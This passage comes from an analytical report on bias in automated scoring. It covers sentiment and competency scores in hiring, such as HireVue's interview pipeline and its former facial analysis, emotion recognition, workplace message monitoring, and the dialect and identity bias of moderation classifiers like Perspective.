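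The setting probably encouraged participants to defer to the recommendations. The candidates were equally good, so a recommendation could serve as a tie-breaker, and the participants were online volunteers with no stake in the outcome. A recruiter who has to work with the new employee may examine candidates more carefully. But recruiters also face time pressure, and four minutes for five résumés is not unusually short. The experiment used recommendations, so it does not show how much people would defer to a sentiment score alone.

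### What can shrink the effect

Giving the sentiment score a low weight in the final decision greatly reduces the difference in pass rates. Suppose it makes up 10% of a total score and the other 90% comes from measures with the same standard deviation, no group difference and no correlation with sentiment. The gap of 0.03 then shrinks to 0.003. If 10% of group A passes, 9.4% of group B passes, compared with 5.7% when the sentiment score alone decides. This benefit is lost if the employer first uses the sentiment score alone to discard applicants, or if the other measures come from the same text and share its bias.

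The effect of text length is less predictable. A name that appears once matters less as the text grows. But a dialect runs through the whole text, so if it lowers the score of every sentence, averaging preserves that shift while partly cancelling random errors. This can make outcomes more unequal. If averaging over several sentences halved the standard deviation to 0.05 and left the gap at 0.03, only 3.0% of group B would pass the threshold that admits 10% of group A. Kiritchenko and Mohammad point out that a longer text may also contain several words that indicate a person's group, whose effects could add up.

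Human review is more likely to help if reviewers judge an applicant before they see the score. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, participants who received no recommendations showed no significant racial preference. That won't be true of all recruiters, but their judgement would at least be independent of the software's. Reviewers also need to see people the software rejected. With an average of 2,404 applications per position at pymetrics, nobody could read them all, but an employer could have someone review a random sample.

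### What an audit has to test

Auditors would have less work if they could just measure bias inside the model. The association test by Caliskan and colleagues does this by comparing how close different groups' names are to pleasant words. It is quick and needs no data on applicants. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, examined whether its results predict how unfairly a finished application treats people.

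Researchers took two common kinds of word vectors and deliberately made them more or less biased, either by changing the training text or by adjusting the vectors after training. They built applications on each version and measured the differences in accuracy between groups. One application worked out whom a pronoun refers to, and the others detected hate speech in English and Spanish.

No relationship between bias in the vectors and bias in the application held across all the conditions. For pronouns, the two rose together with one kind of vector but not with the other. For English hate speech, when bias was measured by how much of the abuse the software found, the correlation was positive with one way of changing the vectors and negative with the other. The Spanish results showed no consistent relationship for either gender or migrants. Even with unmodified vectors, switching from one kind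 to the other could reverse the bias. With one kind, the English software's verdicts were right more often about hate speech against men than against women, by 10 percentage points. With the other, they were right less often, by 4 points.

Later studies qualify this result. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis using the same words to measure both kinds of bias, and found moderate to high correlations for pronouns but still little or none for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that a strong correlation from earlier research on gender bias disappeared when the internal measurement used a different set of texts.

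None of these studies tested sentiment scores, and replacing the vectors in Speer's classifier with less biased ones did reduce the gap between names. So bias inside a model can cause bias in its use. But an auditor can't infer the size of one bias from the size of the other, and a vendor's good result on an association test is no evidence that its product treats applicants fairly.

An audit therefore has to test the finished product on the kind of text it will score, with the threshold the client uses. It should report rejection rates as well as pass rates for each job, and follow the decision to the end, including what reviewers do after seeing the score.

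## Hiring and the monitoring of employees

Employers can score the tone and attitude of applicants and employees. They can record applicants answering interview questions and score their words, voices or faces, or buy scans of applicants' social media posts. They can also analyse their employees' messages and survey comments.

Few public cases concern scores for tone. The best-known lawsuits over hiring software, *Mobley v. Workday* and *Kistler v. Eightfold*, concern automated screening in general.

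### One interview from recording to score

HireVue, a company in Utah, sells interviews in which applicants answer set questions on camera with no interviewer present. It has hosted more than 40 million of them. HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025) describes how its software scores an answer:

1. The applicant receives a question and records a spoken reply.
2. Speech recognition software from another company, Rev.ai, turns the recording into text.
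3. A language model turns the text into 768 numbers that represent its meaning. The model is based on RoBERTa, Facebook's variant of BERT, and has 19 versions, one for each competency that HireVue measures, such as adaptability or communication.
4. A statistical model turns the numbers into a score. It learned to do this from answers that trained people had rated on a five-level scale from novice to expert.
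5. The recruiter gets a report, which may sort applicants into top, middle and bottom tiers. The employer decides what to do with each tier.

This score measures competency rather than sentiment. But any product that scores the sentiment of spoken answers from a transcript also relies on the first two steps, so errors in those steps carry over into its scores.

A deaf applicant can be at a disadvantage before software scores anything if the question is spoken and lacks accurate captions.

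In the second step, the usual measure of quality is the word error rate. If the correct transcript has $N$ words, and the software replaces $S$ of them, leaves out $D$ and inserts $I$ that nobody said, the rate is

$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

The word error rate counts every error equally, although some matter far more than others. Suppose an applicant says "The first week was not horrible" and the software leaves out "not". That is one error in six words, or 17%. VADER would give the correct transcript a score of 0.43 and the faulty one −0.54.

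HireVue tested Rev.ai on its own applicants and found average error rates between 7% and 10% for white, Black, Hispanic and Asian people, compared with 15% to 30% for other services. A group at 10% would still get over 40% more errors than a group at 7%, and the range alone does not show which groups had the higher rates. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, but not Rev.ai, and found a wider gap, with average error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

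The *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) by the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, cites a 2024 study in which several systems got half the words wrong, on average, for deaf and hard of hearing speakers. That would be about 75 errors in a 150-word answer, compared with 10 to 15 at the rates HireVue reports for its four ethnic groups.

The software sometimes detects that a transcript is too poor to score. An undated HireVue help page lists a "very strong accent" among the common causes, and one such answer leaves the whole interview without a score. This is a nuisance for the applicant, but the employer at least knows that something went wrong. A faulty transcript that still produces a score is more dangerous, because the employer may not know about the fault.

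In an extreme example from 2021, journalists at MIT Technology Review tested myInterview, a competing product. One of them applied for an invented office job and answered the interview questions by reading a German encyclopedia entry aloud. The software transcribed the German as nonsense English and rated her a 73% match for the job, a score that an employer who saw nothing else would have had no reason to doubt. The company explained that the software had drawn on her intonation.

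The third step introduces associations that language models learn from text. The ACLU cites studies that found racial and disability bias in models like HireVue's, including Hofmann and colleagues' work on African American English. These studies are a reason to test HireVue's product, but they do not show that it is biased, because HireVue trained its model further on more than a million interview transcripts and bias in a language model is a poor predictor of bias in the finished application.

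In a 2026 guide for buyers, HireVue states that its interview models do not consider accent or dialect because they work only on text. This reasoning mostly holds for accent, which leaves little trace in a transcript apart from the errors it causes. But a dialect also consists of grammar and vocabulary, which an accurate transcript preserves.

In the fourth step, the model learns to reproduce scores given by people. HireVue had about 60 raters score the training answers, with two or three raters for each answer. It removed recordings with audio problems or too few words, and re-scored or removed answers on which the raters disagreed strongly. This is ordinary quality control, but if it excluded people with unusual speech more often than others, the model had fewer of their answers to learn from.

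HireVue penalises its model during training for score differences between demographic groups, to keep it from copying the raters' prejudices. This can only work for groups that the developers have labelled. The people in HireVue's latest rating study were 42% white, 26% Hispanic, 20% Black and 12% Asian, which adds up to 100% and leaves no group for Indigenous people. Lindsey Zuloaga, the company's chief data scientist, acknowledged in Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) that it may be harder to tell whether something like a stutter affects the scores.

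HireVue reports that its scores correlate with the human ratings at 0.69 on average. As with sentiment scores, the scores could still be consistently too low for one group despite a correlation across all applicants. The correlation also measures agreement with the raters, not how well the people hired did their jobs.

A facial difference, such as a scar or partial paralysis, does not affect the score when software analyzes only a transcript. It could affect the score when software analyzes facial expressions, since a person who cannot move one side of the mouth may not produce what the software classifies as a smile. It could also influence the judgment of a recruiter who watches the recording.

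Although some HireVue products ignore the voice, the company also sells an automated interviewer that can rate an applicant's English, including fluency and pronunciation. Accent is therefore part of what the software measures. An employer can justify this more easily for a call centre job than for a warehouse job.

### The end of HireVue's facial analysis

HireVue used to score facial expressions as well. On November 6, 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. EPIC's case summary, *In re HireVue*, quotes marketing in which the company promised to collect "tens of thousands of data points" from each interview, including intonation, inflection and "emotions". According to HireVue, facial expressions determined 10% to 30% of a candidate's score.

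EPIC argued that HireVue acted deceptively by denying that it used facial recognition while analysing faces, and unfairly by judging people with a secret formula they could not challenge. It also argued that models built on an employer's top performers could perpetuate past biases. The complaint included no measurements of scores by group, and EPIC lists no decision by the commission.

Maurer (2021) reported in *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* that HireVue stopped analysing faces in March 2020, but the company announced this only in January 2021. In the announcement, *Industry leadership*, Zuloaga (2021) explained that language analysis had improved so much that non-verbal data no longer added significant predictive power. Kevin Parker, then chief executive, told Wired that public concern was also a factor.

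Zuloaga told Fortune that non-verbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and only 4% even for jobs with a lot of customer contact (Kahn, 2021, *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*).

These percentages are consistent with the earlier 10% to 30%, because a feature's share of a score is different from its contribution to accuracy. But if both sets of figures are right, up to 30% of an applicant's score depended on facial expressions that were almost useless for predicting how well the applicant would do the job. Any group whose faces the software misread would have been disadvantaged for practically no benefit to anyone.

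HireVue announced the change together with an audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing, which concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The auditors had examined one ready-made assessment for people starting their careers. In an article that Low (2021) republished, a critic who had read the audit objected that it did not cover the facial analysis for which people had criticised HireVue. HireVue still quotes the audit's conclusion in its 2026 guide.

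The audit's one finding about groups was that minority candidates were more likely to give very short answers, such as "I don't know". The software had trouble scoring these answers, so it sent a disproportionate share of these candidates' interviews to human reviewers. Whether that hurt the candidates depends on what the reviewers did, which Kahn does not report. The auditors also recommended that HireVue investigate how it assessed candidates with different accents.

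Wired reported in January 2021 that HireVue's software still analysed intonation after the company had dropped facial analysis. By 2025, HireVue said that its scored interviews did not use tone of voice either.

The company's own statements show that its older product scored expressions and claimed to capture emotions. Nobody outside the company has published the product's scores by group, and no applicant has proved that they lost a job because of a facial score. A Massachusetts man sued the pharmacy chain CVS in 2023 over interviews that allegedly used HireVue and emotion recognition software. The case was settled out of court in July 2024, so no judgment established what the software had measured or how much it had counted.

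### What software sees in a face

The evidence on how emotion recognition treats Black and white faces is better, although it comes from outside hiring. For *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), Lauren Rhue collected 400 official portraits of professional basketball players from the 2016–17 season. Team portraits are useful for comparing faces because the men dress and pose similarly. Rhue ran the portraits through two commercial products, Microsoft's Face API and Face++, which is made by a Chinese company.

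Face++ rated the Black players twice as angry as the white players on average. Microsoft's software rarely detected anger, but rated the Black players three times as contemptuous as the white players.

Face++ also measures how much a person is smiling, so Rhue could check whether the ratings differed because the white players smiled more. Gordon Hayward, who is white, and Darren Collison, who is Black, had similar smile scores of 48.1 and 48.7 out of 100. Face++ nevertheless rated Hayward 59.7% happy and 0.13% angry, and Collison 39.2% happy and 27% angry.

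That pair illustrates the gap but is much more extreme than the average. Across all the portraits, the gap in anger remained when Rhue controlled for smiling. With Microsoft's software, the gap in contempt appeared when the expression was ambiguous and disappeared as the smile widened. If an employer used such a score, a Black applicant could avoid the penalty only by smiling more than a white applicant had to.

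Ratios can make small differences look large, since a contempt score three times as high as another can still be low. Rhue's study has no independent record of what the players felt, only the software's measurement of their smiles. It covers two products from 2018, one of which, Microsoft's face software, stopped offering emotion recognition to the public in 2022. Still, it is hard to think of a harmless reason for software to find anger in one of two equally broad smiles. The study shows a difference in emotion scores between groups, but it does not examine hiring decisions.

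The scientific basis for reading character from a face is weak. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett told Wired that a smile shows little about a person.

In 2021, the Bavarian public broadcaster, Bayerischer Rundfunk, tested software sold by Retorio, a Munich company, that estimated personality from short videos. It scored five traits that psychologists often use: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. The reporters had an actress give the same answers while they changed her appearance. Her scores shifted when she put on glasses or a headscarf. In other trials, the scores changed when the reporters added a picture or a bookshelf to the background, or altered the brightness of the video.

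Retorio replied that appearance and setting also influence people in ordinary job interviews. This is true, but it undermines the reason for buying the software. Drage and Mackereth (2022), in *Does AI Debias Recruitment?*, cite the test as having debunked a vendor's claims.

The test showed that the software's scores were unreliable, because sitting in front of a bookshelf changed the actress's score for conscientiousness. The change when she wore a headscarf is the most relevant to discrimination, since a headscarf often signals a woman's religion. However, one actress's scores are not evidence that Muslim women consistently do worse. The software could also disadvantage poorer applicants, since richer ones may have better rooms and lighting, though the reporters did not test this. The software scored personality rather than sentiment, and no real applicant lost a job because the one in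 the test was fictional.

Some employers test whether applicants can read emotions. On October 6, 2026, the ACLU (2026) asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation, which sells Emotify, a test in which applicants match facial expressions to descriptions of emotions. According to the ACLU, the test closely resembles those that doctors use to diagnose autism and may therefore screen out qualified autistic people. The complaint is still only an allegation. Emotify does not score the applicant's own expression, but like emotion recognition, it is based on the assumption that a face has one correct reading.

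### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

The most detailed account of someone who may have been harmed by a scored interview is the ACLU's complaint against Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax. The ACLU filed it with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the EEOC on March 19, 2025. It concerns D.K., a deaf Pawnee woman who speaks English with a deaf accent and also uses American Sign Language. What follows is her side, except where stated.

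D.K. worked for Intuit during five tax seasons, first helping customers and then leading a team that supported about 400 colleagues. She received bonuses every year and praise for her communication. In spring 2024, with her manager's encouragement, she applied for promotion to seasonal manager, and in June Intuit invited her to a HireVue interview.

She had already warned the head of Intuit's accessibility team that HireVue might exclude disabled applicants. She asked for a human captioner, but Intuit told her she could turn on subtitles in the software instead. When she started the interview, there was no such option, so she relied on her web browser's automatic captions, which made more mistakes. The assessment took about three hours and included about a dozen video questions.

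Intuit rejected her on August 13. Six weeks later, she received an email advising her to give more concise answers and "practice active listening". D.K. thought HireVue's software had generated the email, because of its return address and generic wording.

Both companies reject the complaint. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive, a news site for personnel managers, that the complaint is based on a mistake because "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment." Intuit called the allegations "entirely without merit" and said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

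HireVue's reply seems plausible, since in 2021 about 80% of its customers had people review the recorded interviews without any automated prediction. The complaint's claim that software scored the interview is an inference from the email, and the complaint includes no score or transcript. D.K. asked for her personnel file in October 2024, but Intuit had provided only minimal documents when the complaint was filed.

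If HireVue is right, much of the argument about speech recognition no longer applies, but the complaint still has a basis. D.K. would still have had to answer questions she could not follow reliably, and a person would have told her, a deaf woman, to work on her listening. In an account published by the ACLU of Oklahoma, D.K. blames both the system and the people who interpreted its results.

An earlier episode in the complaint, which did not involve HireVue, is a clearer example of an inaccurate score. In D.K.'s first year, Intuit used software to measure how closely employees followed a script on customer calls. She scored poorly although she was following the script. She and her manager worked out that the software was not recognising all her words. According to the complaint, her supervisors said nothing could be done about the measure, and Intuit moved her from phone calls to written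 chats.

If the account is accurate, it links the error to both its cause and its consequence. The error changed her duties but did not reduce her pay, since she still received her bonus. The software measured adherence to a script, not sentiment, but a tool that used faulty transcripts to score the tone of calls would fail for the same reason.

The complaint does not allege that anybody scored D.K.'s sentiment. It cites research on groups of speakers, not on HireVue's scores for deaf applicants. D.K. lost a promotion, but the parties dispute whether any automated score contributed.

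No ruling or settlement has become public, and *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, a page by Public Justice, one of the organisations representing her, lists no outcome. The federal part of the case may have become harder. In September 2025, the EEOC told its offices to close all investigations based on disparate impact, the theory that a neutral practice unjustifiably burdens one group more than others. According to the law firm Seyfarth's annual review, *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the agency closed the charges that relied only on this theory. The Employer Handbook's *When the EEOC Walks Away, Employees Can’t Sue the EEOC Instead* describes another Colorado worker whose charge the agency closed after investigating it for about two years.

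D.K.'s claim that HireVue's software discriminated by race depends on disparate impact. Her claim that Intuit refused her proper captions does not, and the EEOC does not direct the Colorado agency. The caption claim may therefore matter more to the case than the claim about the software.

### Babysitters rated for attitude

Predictim, a start-up in California, sold parents automated assessments of babysitters' character. The Washington Post reported in November 2018 that the service, which cost about $25, scanned thousands of a sitter's posts on Facebook, Twitter and Instagram. It then rated the sitter from 1 to 5 for the risk of drug abuse, bullying, explicit content, and being disrespectful or having a "bad attitude".

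One babysitter in the report, aged 24, got the lowest risk rating for drug abuse but a 2 for bullying and for a bad attitude. The software gave no reasons for its ratings, so her potential employer could not tell whether it had found real hostility, a joke or a quotation. Babysitters had to consent to the scan, but a parent could refuse to hire anyone who did not consent.

The attitude rating is closer to a toxicity score than to a sentiment score, and it can be wrong about banter and African American English in the same ways a toxicity score can.

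Gizmodo reporter Brian Merchant tried Predictim on people he knew. His babysitter, who is Black, got a worse rating for disrespect than a white friend who often posted vulgar jokes. Predictim's founders denied that the software took race into account. Merchant compared two people with different posts, so his results cannot show that race or dialect caused the difference. The founders' denial does not rule out discrimination, because software can disadvantage a group without any information about race. A proper test would have scored the same posts in two dialects, or the posts of many Black and white sitters whose attitude people had rated independently. Nobody ran such a test before the service disappeared.

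Facebook and Twitter restricted Predictim's access to their data within days of the report, and the company paused its launch in December. No sitter is known to have lost work because of a rating, but this is weak evidence that none did, because parents can ignore an application without giving a reason.

### Messages and surveys at work

Employers have more text from their staff than from applicants, and more freedom to read it. In February 2024, CNBC reported on Aware, an Ohio company whose software analyses messages in workplace programs such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. The software scores sentiment and toxicity, and looks for bullying, harassment and other risks. Aware said it had data on up to 20 billion interactions by more than 3 million employees. Mimecast, a security company, bought Aware later that year.

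CNBC named Walmart, Delta, Chevron, Starbucks and AstraZeneca among Aware's clients, but clients do not necessarily use every feature. Delta confirmed that it used the software to follow trends and sentiment on its internal social platform and to keep legal records. AstraZeneca said it used Aware's tool for legal searches but not the one for sentiment or toxicity.

Aware's chief executive said the sentiment tool does not name individual employees. It reports on groups, for instance by showing how staff of a certain age or in a certain region respond to a new policy. A separate tool for investigations can identify people.

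Group reporting protects privacy, but it does not protect a group from biased scores. Suppose the scores of individual messages have a standard deviation of 0.30, and the software scores one team's messages 0.03 too low because of how its members write. Nobody would notice this error in a single message. But if the employer averages 900 messages from each of two teams, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages is only about 0.014, and the gap of 0.03 is more than twice that. The report would show a statistically significant difference in morale that does not exist, and adding more messages would make this false result look more certain.

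The software can also miss dissatisfaction because of how a group expresses it, as Thelwall found to some extent with men's reviews. That group's complaints will then count for less when management decides what to fix.

Sentiment analysis of staff survey comments raises the same problems. Employees also use these comments to report mistreatment, and such reports lower a team's average sentiment score just as hostile comments would. The low score may help managers find the mistreatment if they read the comments, but if they treat it as a sign of a bad attitude in the team, they penalise the people who reported the problem.

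No public test has compared Aware's scores by race, gender, disability or dialect, and no employee is known to have lost a job or promotion because of a score. Research on other sentiment and emotion software gives good reason to expect differences between groups, but it cannot show how large they would be in this product. An employer could measure them fairly easily by having a varied panel of staff rate a sample of messages from each group, but outsiders do not have access to the messages.

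### Would a human interviewer be fairer?

Vendors answer these criticisms by comparing their software with human interviewers. HireVue argues that interviewers are inconsistent, and that an applicant's chances can depend on who conducts the interview or on the time of day. It gives all applicants the same questions and scores their answers by the same rules. Applicants can also record their answers when it suits them, which helps people who have jobs or look after children.

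The complaint about human interviewers is well founded. *Racial Group Differences in Employment Interview Evaluations* (Huffcutt and Roth, 1998) combined 31 studies and found that interviewers rated Black and Hispanic applicants about a quarter of a standard deviation lower than white applicants. That is close to the 0.3 gap in the worked example on thresholds, so a strict threshold would have a similar effect. The ratings alone do not prove prejudice, since the applicants may have differed in other ways, but Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment with identical résumés leaves little doubt that some employers discriminate.

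Huffcutt and Roth also found smaller racial gaps in structured interviews, where every applicant gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers by fixed criteria. This supports half of HireVue's argument, but employers can adopt set questions and a rating scale without any software, so the benefit of structure does not depend on automation. HireVue gives recruiters the same rating scale for applicants who opt out of automated scoring. A fair comparison would therefore test the software against a trained person using that scale, rather than an interviewer who improvises.

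In the best recent experiment, *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with either a human recruiter or an automated voice. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in both cases. The automated interviews led to 12% more job offers, and applicants reported gender discrimination about half as often. This is strong evidence that software can conduct a fair and useful interview. The experiment did not test automated scoring, since people evaluated the applicants, and it does not show how the software would perform with a deaf applicant or someone with an accent it rarely encounters.

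HireVue relies mainly on the four-fifths rule and related tests to assess its scores, and a model must pass these tests before an employer uses it. The company says small differences between groups are likely to produce "highly similar passing rates", but this is true only if the employer sets a lenient threshold, which HireVue does not control.

Drage and Mackereth, who examined the promotional material of HireVue, Retorio and myInterview, object more fundamentally that vendors treat race and gender as attributes that software can simply remove, when both shape how people speak and how employers imagine an ideal candidate. This is a strong argument against products that merely hide an applicant's race from the model, but a weaker one against HireVue's method, which uses group labels to find and reduce differences. Because Drage and Mackereth studied advertising and not scores, they cannot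 show that any of the products treats applicants worse than people would.

Software that misinterprets an accent does so in every interview at every employer that uses it, while an interviewer who dislikes the accent affects only the applicants they meet. But a vendor can measure a consistent error and correct it for everyone, which is much harder with thousands of separate interviewers. This is an advantage only if the vendor tests the software on the people it is most likely to fail, and if someone outside the company can check.

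HireVue's opt-out could protect such people in the meantime, but only if they suspect that the software will misjudge them and trust the employer not to hold the request against them. D.K. suspected that the software would misjudge her, but she did not ask Intuit to waive the interview because she feared that asking would hurt her chances of promotion.

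## Moderation of posts and the funding of news

Moderation software assesses far more people than hiring software does, and assesses them again each time they post. Most of it scores text for toxicity or hate, not sentiment. Researchers can test it more easily than hiring software because they can buy access and submit any text, but they rarely see what a site did with a particular score.

### From a score to a missing post

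A site that buys moderation as a service sends each post to the vendor and gets back several scores, such as one for hate and one for threats. The site decides what to do with them. According to *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), it can delete everything above a threshold, leave every decision to moderators, or let the software settle the clear cases and send moderators only the posts close to the threshold. Jigsaw, which runs Perspective, advises against full automation.

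A site can also hold a post for review, put it behind a warning or an age check, block it in some countries, or stop recommending it. Mistakes are hardest to notice when the site stops recommending a post, because the post doesn't disappear and the writer may conclude that it was too dull to reach many readers.

Suppose a site deletes posts that score above 0.9, queues those between 0.6 and 0.9 for a moderator, and publishes the rest. A harmless comment on a football match scores 0.55 in one dialect and 0.65 in another. The first version appears at once, while the second waits for review. Even if a moderator approves it, the match may be over by then and the writer may have lost the audience.

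People who discuss their own mistreatment are especially exposed to such errors, because a post that reports a racist insult contains much the same words as the insult. Hartmann and colleagues examined 928 texts that commercial services had flagged although the test data labelled them harmless. They estimated each word's influence by masking words and scoring the text again. Depending on the service, between 31% and 62% of the errors were neutral mentions of a group, factual descriptions, or replies that challenged hatred. However, the researchers judged that 2% to 13% of the texts were hateful and had been mislabelled.

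The training data help to explain this. In one dataset the researchers used, 85% of the sentences with a neutral term for a marginalised group were labelled "hate speech". The higher toxicity scores for everyday disability terms fit the same pattern.

### Tweets in African American English

The best-known measurements of false positives by dialect come from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019). The researchers used two collections of tweets labelled by paid online workers, one of about 25,000 tweets and one of about 100,000. A separate program estimated from each tweet's vocabulary whether it was in African American English or in English more typical of white users. The researchers trained a classifier on part of each collection and tested it on the rest.

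| Training collection | Error | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets | Wrongly flagged as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 100,000 tweets | Wrongly flagged as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

A reader who saw only the accuracy figures would have missed the problem. The classifier trained on the smaller collection matched the workers' labels for 94.3% of the tweets in African American English and only 87.5% of the white-aligned ones. Workers had labelled more than three quarters of that collection offensive, and tweets in the dialect were especially likely to have the label. The classifier could therefore agree with the workers about most tweets in the dialect by flagging almost all of them, even though it also flagged nearly half of those the workers had not labelled offensive.

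The classifier made the opposite mistake more often on white-aligned tweets. With the larger collection, it passed 30.5% of those that workers had labelled abusive, hateful or spam, compared with 4.2% of tweets in African American English with the same labels.

These rates were calculated as if the workers' labels were correct. If the workers wrongly called some harmless tweets in the dialect offensive, flagging those tweets counted as a success, and the real false positive rate was even higher.

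Sap and colleagues also scored tweets by 374 Black and 3,184 white people who had stated their race in a survey. The classifier trained on the smaller collection gave Black users' tweets an average 20.0% probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for white users' tweets. The gap was wider, at 38.7% against 18.5%, when the researchers divided a different and much larger set of tweets by dialect. The wider gap makes sense because many Black Americans write in African American English only sometimes or not at all.

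Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, asked whether better labelling would prevent this. They trained the same simple kind of classifier on five collections with different labellers. They then ran the classifiers on 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly used language typical of Black users and 14.5 million by people who mostly used language typical of white users. These are some of the shares that the classifiers flagged:

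| Who labelled the training tweets | Flagged as | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, with an outside reviewer | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Feminist and anti-racist activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Online workers in the United States | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| A different research team | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Online workers, 48% of them in Venezuela | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

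Even the classifier trained on the activists' labels flagged Black-aligned tweets about twice as often. But nobody had labelled the millions of tweets in this test, so the table shows flagging rates rather than error rates. The two groups of tweets could have contained different amounts of abuse.

To reduce that uncertainty, Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained the same strong word. Most gaps shrank, which suggests that vocabulary explains part of the difference, but many remained. Among tweets with a common sexist insult, one classifier labelled 7.4% of the Black-aligned tweets hate speech and 2.7% of the white-aligned ones. Among tweets with the reclaimed slur for Black people, some differences reversed. The classifier trained on US workers' labels called 57.8% of the Black-aligned tweets hate speech and 64.5% of the white-aligned ones. The reversal is appropriate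 because the word is more likely to be hostile when a white person uses it, but the classifier still labelled most of the Black-aligned tweets hate speech.

### Telling the raters who is speaking

If people mislabel tweets because they don't recognise the dialect, telling them about it should help. Sap and colleagues tested this with 1,351 tweets and three separate groups of online workers. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw an estimate of its dialect, and the third saw the tweet and its author's likely race. Five people in each group rated each tweet.

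In 42.5% of ratings of tweets in African American English, workers without the extra information said the tweet could offend someone. The figure fell to 33.1% when workers knew the dialect and 30.1% when they knew the likely race. When workers were asked whether a tweet offended them personally, only knowing the likely race made a significant difference.

However, besides learning the dialect of the tweets, the workers read instructions explaining, with examples, that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them. The experiment therefore tested the dialect label and this advice together. Some workers may also have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. For a company that wants better training data, why the ratings changed may not matter much, provided that the new ratings are closer to how speakers of the dialect understand the tweets. The experiment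 did not check whether they were, and about three quarters of the workers were white.

Raters' beliefs affect their ratings, as does their knowledge. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) compared people's toxicity ratings with their answers to a questionnaire on racist beliefs. Those whose answers were more racist tended to see less toxicity in insults against Black people, but more in ordinary African American English. For anti-Black language, Perspective's scores matched these people's ratings better than other people's.

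Classifiers trained on labels from language models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3, rather than from human raters, also had higher false positive rates for African American English.

The 2019 error rates come from research classifiers that nobody would choose today. They are good evidence of how the bias arises, but a poor estimate of how often a current product makes the mistake.

### Drag queens and white nationalists

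Sap and colleagues also tested Perspective itself. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%, although the two sentences mean the same thing in African American English. In two collections of tweets gathered for research on abuse, Perspective's scores correlated with how strongly a tweet resembled the dialect, at 0.31 and 0.45, but in a random sample of tweets the correlation was only 0.06. Because a correlation over all tweets averages across writers, it can be low even if some are affected much more than others. Someone who writes in the dialect but never swears may rarely be flagged, while someone whose ordinary speech includes a few particular words may be flagged again and again.

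In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) applied Perspective to tweets by prominent drag queens in the United States. Perspective gave a significant number of the drag queens' accounts higher toxicity scores than those of white nationalists. When the researchers read the tweets, they found that many contained words that outsiders would take as insults but that meant something else among LGBTQ people. Linguists use the term "mock impoliteness" for this trading of exaggerated insults between friends, which is partly a way of coping with real hostility.

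According to *Language of White Supremacy*, a report by the ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, white supremacists use little profanity in their online conversations. This would explain the white nationalists' lower scores. The report recommends that platforms give profanity less weight and pay more attention to the message.

Perspective's developers defined a toxic comment partly by whether it is likely to make someone leave a discussion, not by rudeness alone. A courteous argument that some races are inferior can easily drive someone away, while an affectionate insult between friends usually doesn't. By that definition, the tool was wrong both to give polite racism low toxicity scores and to give friendly insults high ones.

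The researchers compared whole accounts and did the scoring themselves, so the comparison does not show that Twitter or any other platform removed a drag queen's post because of a Perspective score. The results also apply to an older version of Perspective.

### Audits of commercial services

*Watching the Watchers* (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, 2024) tested moderation services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. Bias against women seemed to have mostly disappeared, but bias against LGBTQ people and people of colour remained. The audit did not include older versions of these services, so the improvement for women is an inference from earlier research on other software.

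The larger audit of 2025 added Perspective and used more than five million queries, run between March and August 2024. One experiment replaced terms for marginalised groups with terms for the corresponding dominant groups. LGBTQ terms raised the scores in every service and in both sets of sentences. The word "gay" had a particularly large effect, averaging 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Terms for women and Black people had smaller effects, and terms for Latino people often lowered the score.

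The finding about people of colour is therefore less simple than the 2024 summary suggests. The evidence of bias in texts about Black people comes more from false positives in existing collections than from swapping the words. Other features of the texts in those collections, such as dialect and reclaimed slurs, could contribute to the errors, and neutralising the word "Black" would not remove those features.

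Google's service produced the most extreme result. Given 200 hateful and 200 harmless texts about Jewish people, it flagged 385, at least 185 of which must have been harmless. A site that deleted every flagged post would have removed almost all posts like these, including the harmless ones. The researchers were puzzled by the service's behaviour in 2024 and could not entirely rule out a mistake of their own, but the pattern persisted when they changed the settings.

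Google tells customers in its documentation not to depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy. That may protect Google, but it doesn't help a small forum choose a threshold. Perspective offered the most guidance of the five services, including an explanation of how a score of 0.7 differs from one of 0.9.

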